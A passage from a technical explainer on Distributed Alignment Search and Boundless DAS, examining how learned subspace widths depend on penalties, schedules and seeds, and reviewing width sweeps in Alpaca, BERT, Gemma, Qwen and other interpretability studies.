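| 0 | 1.52 | 0.00 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 1.00 | 2.52 |

The cross-entropy is identical at $k = 1$, 2 and 3, so more data or longer training would not separate the three sizes. With a penalty, $k = 1$ has the lowest total loss for any positive $\lambda$ up to about 5.9. Above that value, the penalty for copying $v$ is larger than the resulting drop in cross-entropy, and the minimum moves to $k = 0$.

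With a soft mask, cross-entropy has some influence on the width, but the result has little to do with how few dimensions the variable needs. If the edge is too close to $v$, the edit copies $v$ incompletely, and if it is too close to $c$, some of $c$ leaks in. The loss is therefore lowest when the edge lies between them, away from both. Suppose that in a large model one direction holds the variable, 100 hold content that must survive, and the other 3,995 are idle. Without a penalty, training could leave the edge almost anywhere among the idle directions. As the temperature falls, even the slight advantage of a middle position disappears.

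The penalty adds $\lambda/d$ to the loss for each dimension the boundary includes. At a balance point inside the vector, the dimensions in the transition zone lower the cross-entropy by exactly this much on average. In the tutorial, $\lambda/d$ is 1/4,096, or 0.00024. In the earlier example, the useful direction 150 dimensions beyond the boundary had a pull of 0.0009 at $\beta = 50$. This is 3.7 times the penalty per dimension, so the boundary would move outward. At $\beta = 5$ the pull is negligible, and the same boundary would move inward.

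The penalty per dimension depends on $d$ as well as $\lambda$, so values of $\lambda$ from different setups are not directly comparable. For example, a study that sets $\lambda$ to 0.05 and considers at most 128 dimensions has one twentieth of the tutorial's $\lambda$, but its penalty per dimension is 0.05/128 = 0.00039, which is 1.6 times the tutorial's. Keeping $\lambda = 1$ and moving from Alpaca to GPT-2 raises the penalty per dimension by a factor of 5.3.

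The penalty for a full-width block, by contrast, is larger in the tutorial, at 1.0 for all 4,096 dimensions compared with 0.05 for all 128 in the comparison study. The tutorial's penalty is even larger than the cross-entropy of a coin flip between "yes" and "no", which is 0.69. This difference matters for variables that rarely affect the answer. Suppose copying a variable corrects the answer on only 2% of pairs. With the probabilities above, each corrected pair lowers the cross-entropy by 2.94, so the average reduction is 0.059. In the tutorial, that exceeds the penalty for at most 241 dimensions, and if the variable needs more, the total loss is lower with no swap. In the comparison study, it exceeds the penalty for all 128.

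Adam can also weaken the effect of $\lambda$ on how fast the boundary moves. Where the cross-entropy doesn't change with the width, the penalty is the only gradient on the boundary, and Adam rescales it to a step of about 0.01 whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 0.001. A small penalty thus removes idle dimensions about as fast as a large one. In practice, the cross-entropy gradient fluctuates from batch to batch and these fluctuations enter Adam's scaling, so a penalty that is small relative to them moves the boundary more slowly.

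### Collapse to zero

At many layers and tokens, no rotation makes the swap produce the algorithm's answers. Copying a few more dimensions there neither helps nor hurts on average, so the cross-entropy doesn't consistently move the boundary in either direction. With a penalty, the boundary moves steadily inward until no dimensions are left to swap. Wu and colleagues saw this collapse in some of their Alpaca runs and took it as a sign that the representation plays no significant causal role.

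Cross-entropy alone doesn't explain well why the boundary moves reliably to zero at a site with no effect. Without a penalty, the boundary would drift at random there, and it would shrink only if copying did harm. Since the tutorial is also meant to reproduce a key result of the paper, the original experiments probably used a penalty that isn't in the paper's stated objective.

We can check this mechanism with a second price-task tutorial, *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, in which Wu, Du and Pimentel (2023) train Boundless DAS for one epoch at token 78, which they use as a control. The last line of their training log gives a loss of 0.12 and an accuracy of 75%, or four errors among 16 examples. Each error contributes at least 0.69, so the average cross-entropy must be at least 0.17. For the total loss to be 0.12, the boundary term must be −0.05 or lower, which means the penalty had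 pushed the stored boundary below zero.

The trained intervention then scored 64% on the test set, close to the score for no edit, although the code tests it at token 75 instead of 78. A companion data generator in the same tutorial lists the combinations of base and source from which it draws. Across these combinations, a model that makes no mistakes on the task would match the predicted answer 65% of the time if the base were left unchanged, and equally often if it always gave the source's answer. If the training data have the same mix, the cross-entropy at such a site does not push the boundary toward either extreme, and the penalty determines the outcome.

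Collapse can also happen at a site that does hold the variable, if the boundary moves inward before the rotation has aligned with the variable. Suppose the boundary starts at one half. At the full learning rate, a steady inward push takes it to zero in 50 updates. With the warm-up in the three-epoch tutorial, this takes about 123 updates, a third of the run, and $\beta$ is still about 34 at that point. The rotation must produce some benefit within this period to prevent collapse.

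A collapsed block can recover while the temperature $\beta$ is high. At $\beta = 50$ and $b = 0$, the mask still lets through the equivalent of about 25 dimensions of source content, spread thinly over the first few hundred coordinates. If the rotation moves a useful direction into those coordinates, the cross-entropy gradient can increase the boundary again. At $\beta = 0.1$, only coordinate 0 keeps a noticeable weight, 0.25, and recovery is unlikely.

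A boundary below zero closes the mask even earlier. Code can prevent this by clamping the boundary to a minimum before building the mask. But an ordinary clamp passes no gradient once the stored value is below the minimum, so cross-entropy can no longer raise the stored value, while a penalty applied directly to it keeps lowering it. The tutorials use the defaults of pyvene, Stanford NLP's library, for the starting value and any clamp, so a replication should record both, along with the library version.

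### How the settings enter the measurement

The learning rate limits how precisely a run can determine the width. In a 4,096-dimensional vector, a step of 0.01 moves the boundary by 41 dimensions. In the three-epoch tutorial, the rate has fallen only to 83% of its peak by the end, so one update can still move the boundary by about 34 dimensions. The temperature is below 1 for only about the last six updates, when the edge is at most a few dimensions wide but the boundary could still move about 200 dimensions. Learned widths of 300 and 310 from such a run therefore should not count as different.

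The shape of the temperature schedule matters for the same reason. Equal steps keep $\beta$ above 5 for 90% of the run. A schedule that multiplied $\beta$ by a constant factor at each step would reach 2.2 halfway through, leaving much more time for fine adjustment but less for exploring with a wide edge. With the same penalty strength, the boundary could then stop at a different width.

The effects of both depend on run length. If all its gradients pointed the same way, the boundary could move about 2.8 times the length of the vector in the three-epoch tutorial, but only 0.9 times in the one-epoch tutorial. One epoch is enough to shrink a block from half the vector to nothing, but it leaves little time to correct a premature collapse. In a site with a wide block, a short run might also end before the penalty has finished removing idle dimensions.

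The rule for choosing a checkpoint is another source of variation. Wu and colleagues evaluated the rotation every 200 training steps on 200 examples and kept the best one. At an accuracy of 85%, a score from 200 examples has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so chance can easily decide which of two similar checkpoints is kept. If a step is one update, the first evaluation comes at $\beta \approx 39$, when the edge is still about 170 dimensions wide. Two runs with nearly the same IIA could therefore keep rotations fitted at very different edge widths.

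No published ablation of Boundless DAS appears to vary $\lambda$ or the temperature schedule and report the resulting widths. The closest evidence comes from a different method, in *Adaptive Width Neural Networks* (2025), which trains networks that learn how many neurons each layer should have. Removing regularisation and bounded activations left performance about the same but clearly increased the widths. In some configurations the layers grew so much that the experimenters imposed a limit of 5,000 neurons to save time. Further checks suggested that regularising the weights did the most to keep the widths stable. The method has no rotation, and its regularisation differs from a direct penalty on width, so the size of the effect may not be the same in Boundless DAS. But the results show in trained networks, as the four-coordinate example does on paper, that good performance can leave the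 width largely undetermined.

Similar ambiguity arises in the search for circuits, the sets of connections in a network that carry out a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, using an algorithm that removes connections one by one. Repeated extractions under the same conditions gave different circuits that performed the same computation. The researchers argue that when several connections can substitute for one another, small differences in the input determine which ones the algorithm keeps. Similarly, in Boundless DAS, the penalty, the learning rates, the schedule and the stopping point can all determine how many of the dimensions that barely affect the answer remain in the block.

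## What did the Alpaca experiment find about width?

Wu and colleagues first tested Boundless DAS on the price task from the previous section, in which Alpaca 7B judges whether an amount lies between two bounds and is right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. They looked for each algorithm's variables in seven of the model's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt.

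| Algorithm | What the swap should copy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 |
| Left and Right Boundary | that check, or a separate one for the upper bound | 0.86 |
| Mid-point Distance | the number halfway between the bounds | 0.70 |
| Bracket Identity | both bounds together, as one variable | 0.72 |

Each score is the highest across all combinations of layer and token. The first two algorithms score slightly above Alpaca's own accuracy, which can happen because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than it reached by itself. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the amount against the bounds and doesn't use the mid-point or treat the bracket as a single unit. They don't report how wide the block was at these best sites. Their evidence on width comes from a separate analysis that pools runs from their experiments.

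### Accuracy held while the block shrank

Wu and colleagues used this analysis to check that learning the boundary doesn't reduce accuracy and to find out how many dimensions the variables need. They sampled 100 training runs and split them into a "success" group, where the block still had some width at the end of training, and a "failure" group, where it had shrunk to zero. For each group, they plotted the width and the IIA over training.

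In the success group, IIA rose early and then stayed level while the block kept shrinking. Wu and colleagues conclude that each variable needs only 5–10% of the representation space, or about 205 to 410 dimensions in Alpaca.

The widths in their plot are easy to misread because the two curves share an axis but not a scale. A value of 1 means 100% for IIA, but half of the hidden vector for width, so a block with 5% of the dimensions appears at 0.1. The scale probably comes from the algorithm with two variables, where the second boundary is fixed at twice the first. The two blocks therefore have equal widths, and neither can take up more than half the vector.

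Wu and colleagues give the 5–10% as a share of the representation space, which most naturally means 205 to 410 dimensions. If they took the percentages directly from the axis, the true widths would be half that, about 100 to 205. The paper has no table of final widths to confirm either reading.

IIA stayed level, which is good evidence that a few hundred dimensions are enough at these sites. Early in training, partial copying beyond the boundary could have inflated IIA, but by the end the edge was less than one dimension wide. If dimensions outside the block had been contributing much, IIA should have dropped as the edge sharpened.

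The final width shows how many dimensions are enough under the final rotation. The other 90–95% of the dimensions may have been useful at the start, because the rotation could have moved useful directions inward as the block shrank.

The measurements are also fairly coarse. Each evaluation during training used only 200 examples, so a drop of two or three percentage points as a run's block shrank could be hard to distinguish from noise. Five boundary updates at the full learning rate cover the whole range of widths from 205 to 410.

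### What the success group contains

Wu and colleagues grouped the runs by final width and then plotted width, so the blocks in the success group kept some dimensions by definition. The definition doesn't determine how many dimensions they kept or how IIA changed during training, so those two results are informative.

"Success" also doesn't require a high IIA. The sample may include runs for Mid-point Distance and Bracket Identity, since Wu and colleagues don't mention excluding them. Some of those runs could have kept a block even though their algorithms fit Alpaca poorly. If so, the 5–10% figure would combine widths for a yes/no check, a number and a pair of numbers, from sites where the swap worked well and sites where it worked only a little.

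The sample of 100 runs is probably a small part of the experiment. Each run took about 1.5 hours on one GPU, and the full set took roughly two weeks on 16 GPUs, which is enough time for up to 3,600 runs. A random sample of this size can still give a reasonable average, but neither the text nor the caption includes the number of runs in each group or the layers and tokens they came from.

If the original runs used the width penalty from the tutorial code, sorting by final width can also favour narrow blocks. The penalty can remove a block when the variable rarely affects the answer and needs many dimensions, and the run would then count as a failure. A run for a variable that rarely affects the answer could therefore be in the success group only if the variable needed few dimensions.

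A width of zero is clearly correct for some failed alignments. As a control, Wu and colleagues also trained on the token just before the amount. Alpaca processes text from left to right, so at that token it cannot yet have compared the amount with anything. A collapse to zero is harder to interpret at other positions. The researchers' project page, Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), lists as a limitation that their evaluation can rank proposed alignments but doesn't support firm conclusions about failed ones.

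### One width for two variables, and three runs per site

The equal-width restriction affects only the Left and Right Boundary algorithm, because the other three algorithms have one variable each. If its two checks need different numbers of dimensions, the shared width has to fit the one that needs more, so we learn little about how many the other needs. Each variable has its own block of this width, so at 5–10% each, the two blocks take up 10–20% of the vector.

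Reporting only the best of three seeds has little effect on the comparison between algorithms. With 1,000 test examples, sampling noise raises the best score from three equally good runs by about one percentage point on average, while the gap between Left Boundary and Bracket Identity is 18 points. Differences in training success between seeds could add more, but they would affect all four algorithms.

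Wu and colleagues don't report how the learned width varied across the three seeds at the same site, so we can't tell how repeatable the measurement is. If three runs at one site had ended at 210, 230 and 220 dimensions, we could treat the width as a property of the site, but if they had ended at 60, 220 and 400 with the same IIA, it would mostly reflect the training run. The pooled range of 5–10% is compatible with either case.

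The widths and the best IIA scores may also come from different points in training. The boundary analysis sorts runs by their final width, but the test scores come from the best rotation saved during training. If that rotation was saved mid-run, its block was probably wider than the final one. The two results together therefore don't show that Alpaca reaches an IIA of 0.90 with 5–10% of its dimensions.

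A width, even an exact one, describes only one hidden vector. Wu and colleagues found that the boundary checks are complete by about layer 10 at token 75, and they suggest that the model later copies them to the final token. In the tutorial on voting mechanisms, they call it strange that one variable has several good sites, and they examine tokens 75 and 80 in layer 15. If each site holds its own copy, the width at one token doesn't include the dimensions that the model uses for the same variable at the other sites.

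### No comparison with a fixed size

Wu and colleagues don't compare Boundless DAS with standard DAS at the same site in Alpaca. To check that the learned boundary doesn't reduce accuracy, they compare early and late stages of the same runs. This is useful, but the early stages have a wide block, a soft edge and a partly trained rotation, so several things change at once. A separate run of standard DAS would keep the block size fixed and train the rotation for that size throughout.

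Such a comparison at one site would have used less than 1% of the roughly 5,400 GPU-hours available over the two weeks. Ten sizes with three seeds each would take 30 runs, or 45 GPU-hours at 1.5 hours per run. A sensible set of sizes would include 1, 4, 16 and 64 dimensions and several between 205 and 410.

Without these runs, the experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper makes. It gives evidence that 5–10% of the dimensions is *enough* for a variable, but showing that the variable *needs* that many would require evidence that smaller blocks score worse. If standard DAS reached the same IIA with 16 dimensions, the learned width would be more than ten times the minimum. This is a serious possibility for a variable with only two values.

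### The same width in random directions

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues separated the size of the block from its direction by keeping the learned boundaries but replacing the trained rotation with a random one. At layer 10 and token 75, IIA for Left and Right Boundary fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Other sites also showed large drops. This experiment changes only which directions the swap copies and keeps the same model and width, whereas their control on an untrained LLaMA trains a new rotation.

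A short calculation shows why the score falls so far. The swap projects the difference between source and base onto the block's subspace. Let $P$ be this projection for a block of $k$ dimensions in random directions. Averaged over all rotations,

$$\mathbb{E}[P] = \frac{k}{d}\,I.$$

Suppose Alpaca represents a variable along one direction, with the variable's value given by the hidden vector's coordinate in that direction. Intervening on a random block with 5–10% of the dimensions then moves the coordinate, on average, only 5–10% of the way from its base value to its source value. This is usually too little to change the answer, so the result should be close to that of leaving the base alone. Wu and colleagues put chance at 0.5 for most of their experiments, and 0.53 is only slightly higher.

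The control therefore shows that width alone doesn't produce a high IIA. A few hundred dimensions work only if they point in the right directions, as the trained ones do. But the control doesn't show whether the trained block is wider than necessary. Because the average projection depends on the size of the block, a random block would copy the same 5–10% of a variable whether the variable used one direction or 300. We would expect a low score in both cases.

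The same random-rotation control gives a better baseline for the two algorithms that fit poorly, Mid-point Distance and Bracket Identity. Both still score about 0.60 at this site because their labels are unbalanced. Their best scores, 0.70 and 0.72, are only about 0.1 higher, compared with a gain of 0.30 for Left and Right Boundary. This comparison is approximate because those best scores may come from other layers or tokens.

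A test with new bounds also supports the learned directions. Wu and colleagues trained an alignment for Left Boundary on prompts with the range 5.49 to 8.49, then tested the same rotation on the range 2.51 to 5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second, so the block isn't specific to one pair of prices. But the test copies the whole block, so it would give the same result if most of the block's dimensions were unused.

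### The tutorial's rerun

In the tutorial for Boundless DAS, Wu repeats the Left Boundary experiment at layer 15 and token 80. Before any edit, the model answers 92% of 5,000 sampled questions correctly, compared with 85% in the paper. After training, the swap gives the predicted answer on 96% of about 1,000 test pairs, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. This is a large effect if the unedited model gives that answer on about 65% of the pairs, the estimate from the previous section.

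The rerun confirms that the method can find an accurate alignment for this variable, but it isn't an independent replication because one of the method's developers ran it. It adds almost no evidence about width, because the tutorial never prints the learned boundary. Its training log implies only an upper limit of 31%, which is compatible with the paper's 5–10% but also with 1% or 25%. Printing the stored boundary after training would take one more line of code.

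A later application of the method does report a width for each model. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to find the information that distinguishes frequency bands in Pythia models. They reached an IIA of 1.0 with about 29 dimensions in Pythia-70m (5.7% of the hidden vector) and about 12 in Pythia-1.4b (0.6%). The first share is within the range for Alpaca and the second is far below it, but neither result tests the Alpaca estimate because the task, the penalty and the largest width allowed were all different.

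## How much does a hand-chosen size change the results?

In studies that repeat DAS with several fixed sizes, IIA usually changes by only a few percentage points over most of the range. It drops further when the block is too small for the variable, and sometimes when the block is very large. The ranking of competing algorithms changes less than their scores do. There is much less evidence on whether DAS finds the same directions at each size.

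Changing the size can change the scores, the ranking of the algorithms, or the directions found. Suppose that between $k = 8$ and $k = 64$, algorithm A's IIA rises from 0.90 to 0.94 and algorithm B's from 0.70 to 0.75. The scores depend on the size, but the ranking doesn't, because A fits better at both. A's 8-dimensional subspace might lie entirely inside its 64-dimensional one, or the two might have little in common. A stable ranking is enough for comparing algorithms, but interpreting a particular direction or using it to steer a model also requires stable directions.

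### The sizes in the original DAS paper

Geiger and colleagues tried three sizes in each network. In the small networks that classify whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, they compared three algorithms. One computes the relation within each pair, one computes only the left pair's relation, and one stores only the identity of the first object. The table gives IIA in the first hidden layer, where chance is about 0.50.

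| Network width | Dimensions per variable | Both relations | Left relation only | First object's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

In the narrower network, the score for both relations rises by 12 points from the smallest block size to the largest. The identity algorithm stays at chance at every size, so no choice of size would have made it look plausible. At the largest size in each network, the two blocks together leave no dimensions of the vector for other content. This does no harm here because the output depends only on the two relations.

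The column for the left relation suggests that training sometimes misses a good block. With 8 dimensions per variable, the algorithm with both relations scored 1.00, and its training data included swaps of one relation at a time, so one of its two blocks must work almost perfectly for the left relation alone. But when Geiger and colleagues trained a rotation for just the left relation at the same size, the best of three runs reached only 0.90. If both results come from the same network, as the description suggests, the ten-point gap is due to training rather than too few dimensions.

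Their other experiment used BERT, an older language model with 768 coordinates per hidden vector. They trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. The full algorithm checks whether the sentences contain a negation and whether the first word entails the second. The alternatives represent only the entailment or only the identity of the word.

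| Algorithm | Layer | 64 dimensions | 128 dimensions | 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and entailment | 7 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| | 9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | 11 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Entailment only | 7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 11 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Word identity | 7 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| | 9 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| | 11 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

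Most rows change by three points or less, even though the block grows fourfold. The ranking is stable where the gaps are large, but in layer 7 it depends on the chosen size. There, the entailment algorithm is one point behind word identity at 128 dimensions and three points ahead at 256.

In layer 11, two of the three scores fall when the block grows from 128 to 256 dimensions. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because Geiger and colleagues report IIA on the training data, where overfitting would raise the score. The two blocks for negation and entailment take up 512 of the 768 dimensions, which may leave too little room for other content, but the score also falls for the word-identity algorithm, which has only one block. Training may again have missed a good rotation. The table contains only the best of three runs per cell, so we can't see how much the runs varied.

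### Why a plateau is expected

The size often matters little for the same reason as in the four-coordinate network from the first section, where the extra dimensions held content that the later layers ignore. More generally, suppose a variable needs $p$ dimensions, other content that must survive needs $q$, and these directions are perpendicular. A perfect block then exists for every size in the range

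$$p \le k \le d - q.$$

In the small example, $d = 4$ and $p = q = 1$, so the plateau runs from 1 to 3. In the 4,096-dimensional example from the section on training, where $p = 1$ and $q = 100$, it would run from 1 to 3,996. A learned width, such as the 5–10% that Wu and colleagues report for Alpaca, could lie anywhere on a plateau like this.

When an algorithm has several variables, their blocks must share the available dimensions. With $n$ variables and $k$ dimensions for each, the upper limit becomes $nk \le d - q$, where $q$ now counts only the content outside the variables. If we treat $c$ in the small example as a second variable, each block can have at most two dimensions. The variable that needs the most dimensions sets the lower limit.

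The formula gives the best score any rotation could reach. In a trained network, some content affects the output only slightly or only on some inputs, so the plateau has sloping ends. A measured curve also depends on how well training finds a good rotation and how well that rotation works on new pairs.

### When the block is too small

The number of dimensions a variable needs depends on both how many values it has and how the network arranges them. Ten values on a line span one dimension, and ten on a circle span two. Ten values can span as many as nine dimensions if no such pattern links them.

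*Beyond the Readout* reports experiments near the lower limit. The researchers used DAS to swap the result of an addition or subtraction in Gemma4-12B-it, a model that takes both text and images. The result was a whole number from 0 to 99, and a swap counted as correct only if the model then wrote the entire target number. They tried swapping 16, 22 and 32 dimensions of the 3,840-coordinate hidden vector in layer 43 of 48.

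They had found the highest accuracy at $k = 32$ in an earlier sweep, so they looked for the smallest size that kept at least 90% of that accuracy in all four conditions (addition and subtraction, in text and in images). Two conditions fell short with 16 dimensions, but all four passed with 22. After longer training at this size, accuracy ranged from 69% to 86% across conditions. The plateau here starts somewhere near 20 dimensions, or about 0.6% of the vector.

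This estimate is rough. The standard setup used at most 128 pairs to test whether the model writes the whole number. At an accuracy of 75%, 128 pairs give a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, so a score at the 90% threshold would be only about two standard errors below the reference. The final runs at $k = 22$ also trained longer than the runs in the sweep. With the same extra training, 16 dimensions might have passed.

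The block may need so many dimensions because the answer has two digits. The model's output layer distinguishes the ten digits using directions that span nine dimensions. If each digit of the answer needed its own nine dimensions, the block would need 18, which is between the size that failed and the size that passed. The sweep can't confirm this, since the model could represent the number more compactly before writing it out.

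The choice of $k$ also affects a later finding. The researchers split each 22-dimensional block into nine directions that control the digit about to be written and 13 that hold the number for later use. The second part has 13 dimensions only because that is what remains after subtracting nine from 22, and the same procedure with $k = 32$ would have given 23. The researchers state that the size of this part follows from the choice of $k$, but a reader who sees only "a 13-dimensional latent subspace" could mistake it for a measurement.

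A variable with many values can also fit into very few dimensions. Grant and colleagues aligned a single dimension in a counting network with 20 coordinates, and this transferred the running count correctly in 82.6% of swaps. The score was almost the same, 84.7%, for the yes/no variable that marks whether the network is still seeing items or already responding. One reason the count fits so well in one dimension is that it lies roughly along a line. These alignments used a general invertible linear map, which can stretch axes and tilt them towards one another, so a rotation might need more dimensions.

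Conversely, a yes/no variable can need more than one dimension. In the 16-dimensional relation network, each relation is either "same" or "different", but giving each one a second dimension raised IIA from 0.88 to 0.97. This can happen when later layers use several features that together indicate the relation, because copying only one leaves the others at their base values.

A small block can also distort the ranking of candidate algorithms. Suppose algorithm A's variable needs one dimension and algorithm B's needs two, and both describe the network perfectly. Only A reaches 100% at $k = 1$, but both do at $k = 2$. A researcher who tests only $k = 1$ would reject B because the block was too small. The Qwen2.5-3B experiment in the first section shows that too small a block can lower the score by more than ten points.

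### Large blocks and the ranking of algorithms

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, ran a sweep to check a ranking. They asked Qwen3-4B-Base questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Their preferred algorithm has two variables, the log difference between the numerals and the log difference between the unit scales. Here 110 cm has the larger numeral and 1.2 m has the larger unit.

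One rival algorithm converts each quantity to a common scale and compares the results, which also takes two variables. Another keeps both numerals and both units as four separate variables, and a third combines the difference between the numerals with the two separate units. Each set of variables is enough to answer every question correctly, so correct answers alone can't distinguish the algorithms, but swaps can because they replace different quantities under each one.

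In the main experiment, Sasaki and colleagues swapped 1,024 dimensions in total, divided evenly among an algorithm's variables. They then repeated the comparison with totals of 256, 512 and 2,048, using one model and one set of length units. The preferred algorithm had the highest IIA at every total, and the order of the others didn't change.

Dividing a fixed total evenly gives an algorithm with fewer variables more dimensions for each.

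| Total dimensions | Each of two variables | Each of three variables | Each of four variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 85 | 64 |
| 512 | 256 | 170 | 128 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 341 | 256 |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 682 | 512 |

Dividing the same total number of dimensions among the variables could favour the preferred algorithm over its four-variable rival, because each of its two variables gets twice as many. A fairer test compares the preferred algorithm at a total of 512 dimensions with the four-variable one at 1,024, so that every variable has 256. The common-scale rival also has two variables, so the division can't explain its lower score.

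The sweep doesn't cover small blocks. Even at the lowest total, each variable in the two-variable algorithms had 128 dimensions, nearly six times as many as the whole block in *Beyond the Readout*. We can't tell from the sweep whether the ranking would hold at $k = 1$ or $k = 8$.

Sasaki and colleagues also averaged the IIA in this sweep over nine layers, from 8 to 24, which can hide changes in single layers. In the BERT experiment, for example, moving from 128 to 256 dimensions lowered the average score for negation and entailment only from 0.85 to 0.84, but it lowered the score in layer 11 by 0.06.

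The training seed can change the score as much as the size does. With the preferred algorithm at the standard size, three runs by Sasaki and colleagues scored 0.917, 0.935 and 0.955 in layer 20. The gap of nearly four points is unlikely to be entirely sampling noise, since the standard error of each score on 1,000 test examples is about 0.8 points. In layer 8, the three scores were within a point of one another. A sweep with one run per size could therefore show a rise or fall of several points in one layer and almost none in another, even if size had no effect.

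Grant and colleagues found higher IIA in wider networks and suggest that more dimensions make it easier for two variables to occupy perpendicular subspaces. But the block sizes in their default rule also increase with width, from 10 and 16 dimensions in a 20-dimensional network to 16 and 64 in a 128-dimensional one. At $k = 16$, the 20-dimensional network has four dimensions left for everything except the count, while the wider network has 112. Testing the same block sizes in every network would help separate the effect of network width from the effect of block size.

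### When more dimensions lower the score

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12, 16 and 32 dimensions and found the best results at very small sizes. They studied how language models represent whether an answer is correct, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Swapping the block between a correct and an incorrect answer should reverse the prediction of which one is correct.

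The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Model | Best size | AUC at best size | AUC at 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
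| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

Every model's score fell at 32 dimensions, but Cho and colleagues don't count Llama's drop of less than one point as a decline. They conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect in these models.

The declines are weaker evidence than they appear. The best size is by definition the one with the highest score, so 32 dimensions would usually score lower even if size had no real effect. The AUC of an ordinary linear classifier on the same models and questions had a standard deviation of one to four points across data splits, about as large as the declines.

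The positions of the peaks are more informative. If size made no difference and each of the nine sizes were equally likely to perform best, all five peaks would fall between 1 and 5 dimensions about 5% of the time.

A separate sweep by Cho and colleagues supports the same pattern. It used no swaps, and instead trained classifiers on subspaces chosen for how strongly they vary with correctness. Scores for all 11 models peaked between 2 and 8 dimensions. GPT-2's score fell from 0.758 with three dimensions to 0.621 with 32, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's fell only from 0.951 to 0.939. The researchers explain that the extra directions carry variation unrelated to correctness, and that a classifier trained on a fixed number of labelled answers fits some of this noise.

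The same could happen in DAS. Choosing a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional vector means setting $k(d-k)$ independent numbers. In GPT-2, where $d = 768$, a three-dimensional subspace requires 2,295 numbers and a 32-dimensional one requires 23,552. Training on about 650 questions leaves many ways to fit accidental patterns, and a larger subspace adds more.

However, these counts don't reliably predict a decline in accuracy. In *Beyond the Readout*, a 32-dimensional block involves about 122,000 numbers and training used at most 4,096 pairs, yet 32 dimensions gave the best accuracy on held-out tests. The block must encode a different variable in each of the two tasks. A number from 0 to 99 may need 20 dimensions, so a larger block helps, while a yes/no variable may gain nothing after the first few.

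Cho and colleagues also measure a different outcome from the other sweeps. They describe it as a prediction of correctness from the hidden state, whereas the other studies score the network's output after the swap. A direction that helps predict whether an answer is correct may not be one the model uses to write an answer. Their peak at one to five dimensions therefore isn't a good guide to choosing $k$ for swaps in a running model.

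### Whether the directions stay the same

On a plateau, blocks with identical scores can contain different directions. In the four-coordinate network at $k = 2$, the block with $v$ and $u_1$ and the block with $v$ and $u_2$ both reach 100%, but they share only one of their two dimensions.

*Beyond the Readout* uses a measure of overlap that makes this precise. Let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two blocks. Then

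$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_A^{\top} Q_B \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_A, k_B)},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Q_A^{\top}Q_B$. The overlap is 1 if the smaller block lies inside the larger one and 0 if the blocks are perpendicular. Two random blocks have an expected overlap of $\max(k_A, k_B)/d$.

Large blocks can have a low overlap even when they agree completely on the variable. Take the 4,096-dimensional example with one useful direction and 3,995 idle ones, and suppose two runs each find a perfect block of 200 dimensions. Both contain the useful direction and fill the other 199 places with random idle directions. Their expected overlap is

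$$\frac{1 + 199^2/3{,}995}{200} \approx 0.055,$$

barely above the 0.049 expected for two unrelated blocks. At $k = 1$, the same two runs would have an overlap of 1. Overlap is therefore most informative at the smallest size that reaches the plateau.

The evidence from trained models comes from different runs at one size. For text arithmetic in Gemma4-12B-it, the 22-dimensional blocks for addition and subtraction had an overlap of 0.45, and blocks for the same operation from different seeds overlapped more. Random blocks in the full vector would have an overlap of about 0.006. Training started inside a smaller subspace that contained most of the variation in the hidden vectors, so some of the overlap may come from that shared start, but DAS still seems to find some of the same directions across runs.

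The remaining differences can affect later results. The researchers applied blocks trained on text addition to image addition, and scored the transfer on a scale where 0 means no better than a random block and 1 means as good as a block trained on images. Averaged over the image runs, the blocks from the three text seeds scored 0.25, 0.31 and 0.35. They all had the same size and training procedure, so a claim about how well text directions work for images would depend noticeably on the seed.

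Geiger and colleagues also tested what a block contains by training a second rotation within BERT's layer 9 block for entailment. They were looking for a subspace half the block's size that encodes the identity of the first sentence's word. This subspace scored 0.97 or 0.98 at all three block sizes. They conclude that the apparent entailment variable is a pair of word identities from which the relation can be worked out. The perfect IIA for entailment did not reveal this. A block of one or two dimensions would have much less room for word identities, but the smallest block they tried had 64.

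### Reporting a sweep

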